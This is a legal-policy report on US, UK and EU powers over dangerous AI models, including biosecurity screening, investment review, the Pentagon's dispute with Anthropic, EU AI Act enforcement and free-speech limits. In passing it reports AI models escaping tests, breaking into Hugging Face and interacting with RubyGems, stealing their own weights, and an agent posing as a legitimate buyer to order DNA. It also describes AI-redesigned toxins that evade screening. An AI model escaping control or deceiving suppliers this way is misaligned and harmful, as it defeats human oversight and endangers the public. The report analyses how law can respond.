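| He makes the virus | A crime if he means it as a weapon, or if it is listed and he has not registered | A crime if it has no peaceful justification, or if it is listed and he has not notified | A crime under national weapons or terrorism laws |

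Export rules might also apply if the answer, the DNA or the customer crossed a border. Within a country, the DNA order is the best point to stop him, because the supplier sees both his name and the sequence. But American and European law require the least at this point. Because the offence requires knowledge, a supplier that unknowingly made DNA on the select agent list would have a strong defence, so it has little legal reason to check the sequence.

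AI could help an attacker get around the control lists. Screening software compares a DNA order with known sequences, and an AI model can propose a protein that acts like a listed toxin but has a different sequence. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that several screening tools had failed to detect redesigned toxins. The updated tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants NIST to have statutory authority to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

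If an AI agent placed the order on its own initiative, the criminal offences would not apply because no person would have the necessary knowledge or intent. Customer checks could still work, because they do not depend on proving a motive. The agent would have to pose as a legitimate buyer and find somebody to receive the parcel, and a supplier that checked the buyer's identity properly might refuse the order even without learning that the customer was an AI agent.

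## Powers over ownership, investment and government supply

Some existing laws control who may buy an AI company or its technology, and whose AI the government may buy. The UK, the US and the EU all screen investments for security risks. US officials can also exclude a supplier from government contracts as a supply-chain risk, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026.

### The UK's National Security and Investment Act

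Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who plans to acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors must notify the government and wait for clearance. A deal that closes without clearance is void. AI is one of the sectors, but the 2021 regulations limited that sector to companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking things, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. A developer whose general-purpose model finds software flaws would probably be covered.

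Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, usually for up to five years afterwards, if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. This power extends to assets, including "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act gives source code, algorithms and software as examples, so model weights qualify. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets it use the asset, or use it more than before, so a licence is enough. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

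If ministers find a risk, they can make a final order that blocks the deal, reverses it or attaches conditions, as long as the order is necessary and proportionate. Disobeying the order can lead to five years in prison, or a fine of £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was a technology licence that involved no sale of shares or patents. The University of Manchester had agreed to let a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, use its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors. The sensors have a small processor in each pixel, so a camera can analyse an image without sending it to a separate computer, which is useful in drones and robots. In July 2022 the Business Secretary prohibited the licence because the technology could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security.

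Ministers could use the same reasoning to stop a London developer from licensing its model weights to a foreign company, or to allow the licence only if the buyer secured the weights properly. They might also be able to restrict hosted access. A business that subscribes to a model acquires a right to use software, and a literal reading of the Act would treat that as gaining control of an asset. The Act also covers assets held abroad if they are used to supply people in the UK. But a court would probably hesitate to treat every business subscription as an acquisition. The High Court gave ministers considerable latitude in November 2024, when it rejected a challenge by the investment firm LetterOne to an order to sell a broadband company, but that case concerned an ordinary takeover.

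The bigger limit is that the risk must arise from the deal. If a model is likely to escape control whoever owns it, blocking its sale leaves the danger with the seller. Ministers also cannot use the Act to reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it covers only deals since November 2020.

### Foreign investment review in the US and the EU

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. It acts under section 721 of the DPA, which does not expire with the rest of the act. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, for example if the investor gets a board seat or access to unpublished technical information.

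The committee can negotiate conditions, and the president can prohibit a deal on credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security. Courts cannot review that finding, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2014 that the company must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it.

Bullock and colleagues put CFIUS among the less promising powers for overseeing AI, which makes sense because officials must find a danger in the investor rather than in the model. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investors include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and describes their holdings as passive stakes from allied nations. If one of these funds wanted access to model weights, CFIUS could refuse it or require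 tighter security at the company, but it could not use the fund's stake as a reason to order general safety tests.

The EU's 2019 screening regulation lists AI among the technologies that governments may consider when they screen a foreign investment. A government that screens a deal must notify the Commission and the other member states. The other member states can comment and the Commission can issue an opinion, but the country receiving the investment decides. For example, if an American company tried to buy Mistral, France would decide whether to allow it, even if Germany objected.

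In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed on a revision of the EU's foreign investment screening rules that requires every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive areas, including AI. It also covers EU-based investors under foreign control. Buyers will find fewer member states where they can avoid screening, but the final decision on each deal will stay with the member state, and no EU body will be able to block it.

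### Two American supply-chain statutes

A government can also protect itself by refusing to buy from certain suppliers. Two US statutes let officials exclude a supplier whose products might allow someone to tamper with government systems. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| Part | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
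|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Thing covered | Information technology for national security systems | Information and communications technology that an agency buys |
| Person bound | Suppliers and subcontractors to the Pentagon | Suppliers and subcontractors to the agency that acts |
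| Measure allowed | Exclusion from those contracts | Exclusion from the agency's purchases |
| Duration and review | No fixed end; no notice to the company; review barred if the Pentagon limits disclosure | No fixed end; normally 30 days' notice, except in urgent cases; review in the D.C. Circuit |

Congress passed the first law in 2010 because the Pentagon was buying technology from a global supply chain. It passed the second in 2018 with companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei in mind. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of these authorities before 2026, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Officials had not publicly designated any American company by then.

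### The designation of Anthropic

Hegseth had set a deadline of 27 February 2026 when he made his DPA threat in the dispute over Claude's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, are both major Pentagon contractors.

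Formal letters followed on 4 March, one under each statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's stated reasons, which came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that its contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press.

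The government moved away from its claim about disabling Claude after Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that the company might poison a future update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but maintained that Anthropic was different because officials could not trust it.

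Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation by arguing that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable concern for a buyer, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by choosing another vendor. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

Endrias and Rozenshtein set out the main legal objections two days before the letters arrived:

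- An "adversary" that might "sabotage" a system is a hidden enemy, while Anthropic's limits were in a contract that the Pentagon had signed.
- No statute lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors to do private business with a company.
- Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" suggested that he wanted to punish it.
- The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to square with an urgent threat.

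OpenAI announced a classified contract the next day and claimed similar red lines, though there was some debate over whether its limits were as strong as Anthropic's.

### Two courts, opposite results

Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under section 4713. It won a preliminary injunction in California in March and a nearly complete victory there on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin held that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, and that officials had denied it a fair process. She found that the statute targets covert acts or hacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on private business.

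Lin also found that nothing in the record discussed less intrusive measures, and that the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael instead. On 4 March, two days after his memorandum, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

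The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On 25 September the court upheld it two to one.

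CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, gives the fullest account of the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive, because to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully and to "deny" can mean to decline to grant. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

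The statutes' different wording partly explains the conflict, since "any person" is much wider than "an adversary", but it cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Henderson's reading is better, even though the majority could note that "maliciously" qualifies only one of the verbs in section 4713. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and the Supreme Court used a list of examples in the same way when it stopped the CDC's eviction ban.

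On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending at the start of December. Until the court acts, the section 4713 designation stands, and Lin's judgment bars the Pentagon from enforcing the other designation.

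The September ruling would help a government that wanted to keep a dangerous model out of its own systems. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify a designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On that reading, officials could exclude a model that behaved erratically in tests without proving that its developer meant harm. But they could also exclude a model because its developer limits dangerous uses, as happened here, which now gives developers that sell to the Pentagon a reason to offer fewer safeguards.

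### A developer with its own money

If an American company trains a dangerous model with its own profits, keeps it in-house and sells nothing to the government, CFIUS has no foreign investor to review and the Pentagon has no contract from which to exclude the company. The UK government could not make a final order against a British company in the same position until somebody acquired a stake in it or a right to use the model. An EU government would have to wait for a foreign buyer.

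Google and Meta could avoid CFIUS review by funding frontier training themselves. Few start-ups could do the same, because training costs so much that they usually need outside investors. An American start-up that raised all its money from domestic investors would also avoid review.

These powers do little in the other test cases either. Excluding a supplier removes its AI agents and published weights from government computers, but not from anyone else's.

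### Can public contracts reach it?

One reply is that governments buy so much software that they can regulate developers through their contracts. An agency could refuse to buy from any developer that did not test all its models for dangerous capabilities, including the ones it never sells. Contractors would have to impose the same terms on their suppliers.

Government purchasing conditions that apply to the product itself carry fairly little legal risk. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A president could just as easily require test results for biological or cyber risks.

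A contract condition that covers the developer's other models is harder to defend. In the US, the president sets general purchasing policy under a statute about economy and efficiency in procurement. When President Biden used that statute in 2021 to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated, three federal appeals courts kept the rule blocked, although a fourth disagreed. EU law requires contract conditions to relate to what the government is buying, which would probably rule out tests on unrelated models. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar a supplier that threatens national security, but the Act also requires the criteria for awarding a contract to relate to the purchase.

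In 2018, Congress barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A similar law could bar contracts with companies that train frontier models without safety tests, or that buy from such companies. That would put pressure on developers through their private customers, but it would require new legislation.

The financial pressure could be considerable. Anthropic told the California court that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if the government's measures took effect again. But that estimate included the effect of Hegseth's ban on private business, which the government admits it had no authority to impose. Anthropic also risked a contract worth up to $200 million over two years rather than drop its two limits. A developer that objected to safety tests could also refuse, and one that had never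 sold to the government would have no contract to lose.

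## The EU AI Act and the national security exclusion

A developer that takes no foreign money and sells nothing to governments must still comply with the AI Act of 2024 if it has customers in the EU. The Act treats dangerous models much as EU law treats dangerous consumer products. The maker must check that a model is safe, and an authority can order the maker to withdraw it from the market. EU lawmakers had little choice but to take this approach, because the EU treaties let them regulate products but leave national security to the member states.

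### Why national security narrows EU power

In the US and the UK, officials can use special powers on national security grounds, and judges tend to defer to them when they do. In the EU, national security limits the Union's own powers, because under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union it "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission therefore could not have issued an order like the June export order on the ground that a model endangered national security. It would have needed a reason connected with the internal market, such as the safety of a product on sale there.

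Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The state can take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms on a list the Council drew up in 1958. The Court of Justice reads this article narrowly. Italy had bought Agusta helicopters for its police, fire and forestry services without competitive tenders, arguing that the helicopters could also serve military purposes. In 2008 the court held that Italy could not rely on the article for equipment whose military use was "hardly certain". For the same reason, the arms provision probably would not cover a general-purpose AI model.

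The AI Act follows this division of powers. Under Article 2(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor.

### The data retention rulings

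The Court of Justice has held that a government cannot avoid EU law just by citing national security. The cases concerned laws that required phone and internet companies to keep or hand over records of who contacted whom, when and from where.

In *Privacy International*, decided in October 2020, the UK argued that Article 4(2) put its security agencies' bulk collection of these records beyond EU law. The court disagreed, holding that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". EU law applied because the UK had imposed duties on private companies, and an EU directive regulated how those companies handled data. If the agencies had intercepted the data themselves without imposing any duties on the companies, the directive would not have applied.

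On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court accepted that national security can justify more intrusive measures than ordinary crime can. A state may make companies keep everyone's records if it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. In a 2022 case from Ireland, the court refused to let governments treat serious crime as a threat to national security for this purpose.

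Governments still have wide discretion within these limits. In 2021 France's Conseil d'État let the government continue general data retention because of the terrorist threat, but required it to reassess that threat regularly.

By the same reasoning, a French order that made a company stop offering a model would have to comply with EU law even if the reason was national security, and the government would need evidence of a real threat.

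The AI Act's exclusion is harder to get round than the one in the data directive because it applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, wording that lawmakers probably chose with the 2020 rulings in mind. A private company that runs a model solely for French intelligence is therefore outside the Act. But France could not exempt a public chatbot by declaring it vital to national security, since people also use it for other purposes.

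### How the Act defines a catastrophic model

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale danger from the most capable models. It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread at scale through the products companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

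This definition does not require a hostile person or a foreign power, so it covers loss of control much better than the older security statutes do. The words "public security" also let the Commission consider an attack on a power grid without claiming any authority over national security.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

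Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by red-team tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories promise to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model's theft of its own weights, within five.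 They also promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they consider unacceptable.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with Article 55 by other means if it offers such a model in the EU. The developer must report incidents itself, whereas infrastructure law usually places that duty on the victim.

### What the Commission can demand

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office, using the following powers.

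| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
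| 101 | Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission's power to evaluate models is especially strong. Under the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's weights, source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

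Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It cannot turn off a server itself, however, so a rich developer could keep a model on sale and risk the fine.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such requirement. However, a court is unlikely to conclude that the Commission needs less evidence for these harsher measures, because EU measures must be proportionate.

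In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had explained that the proposed delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93.

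The AI Office already supervised systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. The omnibus also extended this supervision to systems built by another company in the same group, with some exceptions. For these systems, the office has the powers of a national product safety authority, which include setting conditions before a product goes on sale and making a product inoperable. Product safety authorities can use these measures when a product breaks the rules or is liable to harm its users, so the measures would suit a chatbot that encourages self-harm better than one that helps somebody attack a power grid.

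The AI Office may not have enough staff to use all this authority. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 developers received them, and those whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

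On 11 September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about OpenAI's runaway agents said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

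The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings might open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, imposed a fine or restricted a model.

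According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Fining OpenAI would be difficult because the Commission could not yet impose fines in May, but it could argue that the failure to report continued after 2 August, when it gained that power.

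### A model used only by its developer

The EU AI Act may not cover a frontier model that its developer uses only in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before "placing on the market", which means first supplying the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business. Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", who is someone who places a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from these definitions that the Act has a structural gap for unreleased models.

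The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this by requiring developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. A recital in the Act also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, although a recital cannot override an article.

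The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further in two ways. They treat in-house use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. They also treat all versions that a developer makes from the same initial training run as one model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they help to sort the likely disputes:

- If the in-house model is a version of one already on sale in the EU, the Commission has a strong case.
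- If it is new but writes the code for the developer's commercial products, the Commission has a reasonable case that the work is essential to those products.
- If it is new and does only research, the developer would probably win.

The Act exempts research and testing before release, and lawyers told reporters in October that this puts the summer's break-ins out of its reach. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the break-in at Hugging Face probably does not count as such testing, even though it affected a real company, because the Act defines the term as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg of a better argument for applying the Act, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk. This argument would be strongest if the escaped models were versions of models that the companies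 already sold in Europe.

Even if the Act applies, recalling a model is no use if nobody outside the company has it. The Commission would have to request safeguards instead. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, whom Soares interviewed, suggests restricting the model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. A developer in California might refuse, but if it had European customers it would risk a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

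### A model sold to the public and to a defence ministry

Suppose a Paris developer sells the same model to the public and to the French defence ministry. The Act covers the model because it is sold to the public, so the developer must test it and report incidents. Under recital 24, the Act applies to a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, but not to the ministry's military use of it.

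If the Commission had the model recalled, ordinary customers would lose access but the ministry could keep using it. That might be reasonable if the danger came from criminals among the public, but it would be much less reassuring if the model was liable to escape human control, since it could do that from a military server too. The Commission could ask the developer to fix the model it sells, but only the French government could order the ministry to stop using its copy.

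France might also tell the developer not to give the Commission certain test results. Article 346 would protect information about how the armed forces use the model. France would find it harder to justify withholding test results for the version on public sale, because the AI Act requires the developer to give those to the Commission, and France would again be giving orders to a company that EU law regulates. The Court of Justice would probably let France keep the military details secret but make the developer hand over the rest.

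The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether a model made only for the ministry is excluded. The exclusion for exclusively military use refers to AI "systems", while Article 55 applies to "models", so on a very literal reading the developer of a purely military model could still owe the Article 55 duties. That reading is unlikely to succeed, because the Act separately preserves member states' powers over national security, and the developer could argue that selling a model to a single ministry does not put it on the market in the ordinary sense.

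### Recall compared with the June order

The Commission could achieve something similar to the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, but it would have to follow a very different procedure.

| Point | US order of June 2026 | EU request to restrict or recall | EU interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or an emerging technology essential to national security | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | An urgent risk of serious harm and a provisional finding that the developer broke the Act |
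| Speed | About 90 minutes to comply | Weeks at least, probably months | Possibly days |
| Reasons | No specific details, according to Anthropic | Exact grounds | Exact grounds |
| Chance to respond first | None | Normally at least ten working days | None if the case is too urgent, but a prompt hearing afterwards |
| Court challenge | Very limited | EU General Court, normally within two months | The same |
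| Users affected | Foreigners everywhere, and in practice everyone | Users in the EU | Users in the EU |

The European Union's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) extends to developers the right to reasons and a hearing in the EU's general product safety rules. If the Commission also wants to impose a fine, it must let the developer see the evidence on file and allow at least 21 days for a response to its preliminary findings. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a measure, but a developer can ask the court's president to suspend it while the case continues.

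The EU procedure would have been fairer to Anthropic. The Commission would have had to explain what was wrong with Fable 5, and could not have kept the model offline just for being good at hacking. To use an interim measure, it would have needed a provisional finding that Anthropic had broken a duty, such as the duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. The fact that researchers had bypassed one safeguard might not have been enough for that finding, given how much testing Anthropic had arranged before the release. The Commission could have asked for a better filter instead, which is roughly how the American dispute ended.

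The ordinary procedure is too slow for a model that is already helping people attack hospitals, so the interim measure matters most in a real emergency, but it also has the weakest legal basis. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not mention interim measures against general-purpose models. The Commission put them in an implementing regulation, which under the EU treaties can add detail to a law but not new powers. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, and that the regulation only speeds this up. But a request lets the developer choose between complying and risking a fine, while an interim measure is an order. A developer that lost its European market overnight would have good reason to challenge the Commission's power to issue that order in the General Court.

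## Constitutional limits and the argument over stretching old statutes

Even when a statute plainly gives officials power over AI, a court may stop them from using it to violate a constitutional right. In the US, AI developers would most likely invoke free speech. The relevant case law began in the 1990s, when the government used export rules to keep encryption code from foreigners.

### The encryption cases and prior restraint

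Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code. He sued, arguing that the rules stopped him from teaching his method or discussing it at conferences and online. A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code is speech.

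In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before anyone can hear it. The judges objected that it gave officials "boundless discretion" and applicants no review by a court. The ruling is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing.

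Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in the *Corley* case, the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

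American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A classic prior restraint forbids somebody to publish particular information, and to justify it the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme, such as the film censorship boards that American states once ran. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed these boards only if they decided quickly and a court could promptly review a refusal. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval scheme for AI models as an administrative restraint and to uphold it if it has these safeguards, but they think a law that made AI research secret would have to meet the test for classic restraints.

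The June export order had neither safeguard. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter set no deadline for a decision, and export law allows very little court review. These gaps would be a serious constitutional defect if a model, or access to one, counts as speech.

### Weights, answers and training choices

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model but not the resulting weights. Engineers read and discuss training code, much as Bernstein discussed Snuffle, but a model can have a trillion parameters, and nobody discusses them individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which gives instructions to a machine.

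This view is probably right, but it isn't settled. Part of the support for it comes from the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, and developers often publish weights so that other researchers can study them. Even if weights are speech, an order aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would probably face the intermediate scrutiny applied in *Corley*. The government would have to show that the order served an important interest unrelated to expression and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

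A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection, since they are usually words or pictures. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the speech of the person using the model, and they note that listeners also have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Courts have barely begun to decide the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

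Even if the First Amendment protects a model's output, the government could still restrict some of it. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though the advice was speech. The government could defend a ban on detailed instructions for making a pathogen on similar grounds. Stopping a model from answering questions altogether would be much harder to justify.

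Developers could also argue that training a model to refuse certain requests is a form of expression, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to show. Justice Barrett, who agreed with that ruling, wondered whether it would apply if a company left the choice to an AI. Anthropic could have used this argument to resist an order to remove its safeguards, but another developer could equally use it to resist an order to add some. A rule against helping people make nerve gas would probably survive anyway, because it has nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

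### The tests in Britain and the EU

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act, protects the freedom to receive and impart information. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to the means of transmitting information as well as the content. A British judge could therefore spend less time on whether model weights are speech and more on whether the government had good reasons to restrict them.

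The government must show that its restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as national security or public safety, and is "necessary in a democratic society". A restriction is not necessary if a milder one would do. In 2012 the court found against Turkey after an order against one website led to a block on every site on the same Google hosting service. An order that withdrew a whole model because of a few dangerous answers could fail for the same reason.

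Article 10 does not presume that prior restraints are unlawful, but the European Court of Human Rights examines them very carefully. In 1986 the British government obtained injunctions to stop newspapers from printing *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former MI5 officer Peter Wright. The court accepted the injunctions up to July 1987 but not after that, because the book had by then come out in the US and the information was no longer secret. A British order against publishing model weights would be easiest to defend before their release, and much harder once copies were circulating.

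In the EU, Article 11 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression at least as strongly as the Convention does. But judges allow fast action on security. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council banned the Russian state broadcaster RT across the EU without first hearing from RT's French branch. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July, partly because it was temporary.

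An American developer's case would therefore depend mainly on whether its model counts as speech, while a European developer could expect a court to examine the evidence of danger and the alternatives. The June order would have been hard to defend under the European test, because officials had milder options.

### The argument for acting with old statutes

The argument for using existing powers is that a catastrophic danger may arrive before new legislation does. Some old statutes are broad enough to cover at least part of the danger, and judges allow officials discretion on national security. Officials can also withdraw a mistaken order, but they cannot undo a disaster.

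The claim about timing has good support. Mark and Scher point out that legislators often act only after a disaster. For example, Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Critics reply that stretching old statutes causes some of this delay, because a president who can already hold back a model has little reason to ask Congress for a law that would limit him. This is plausible, but the June order seems to have encouraged legislators to act. Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited it as a reason for their bill. None of these bills has become law, so it is too early to say whether the order helped.

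Broad wording makes it easier for officials to single out a company they dislike. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this complaint about the June order, because the government did not act against rival models with the same weakness. Defenders can answer that officials would have some discretion under any law, and that courts can punish its abuse, as Judge Lin did when she found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic.

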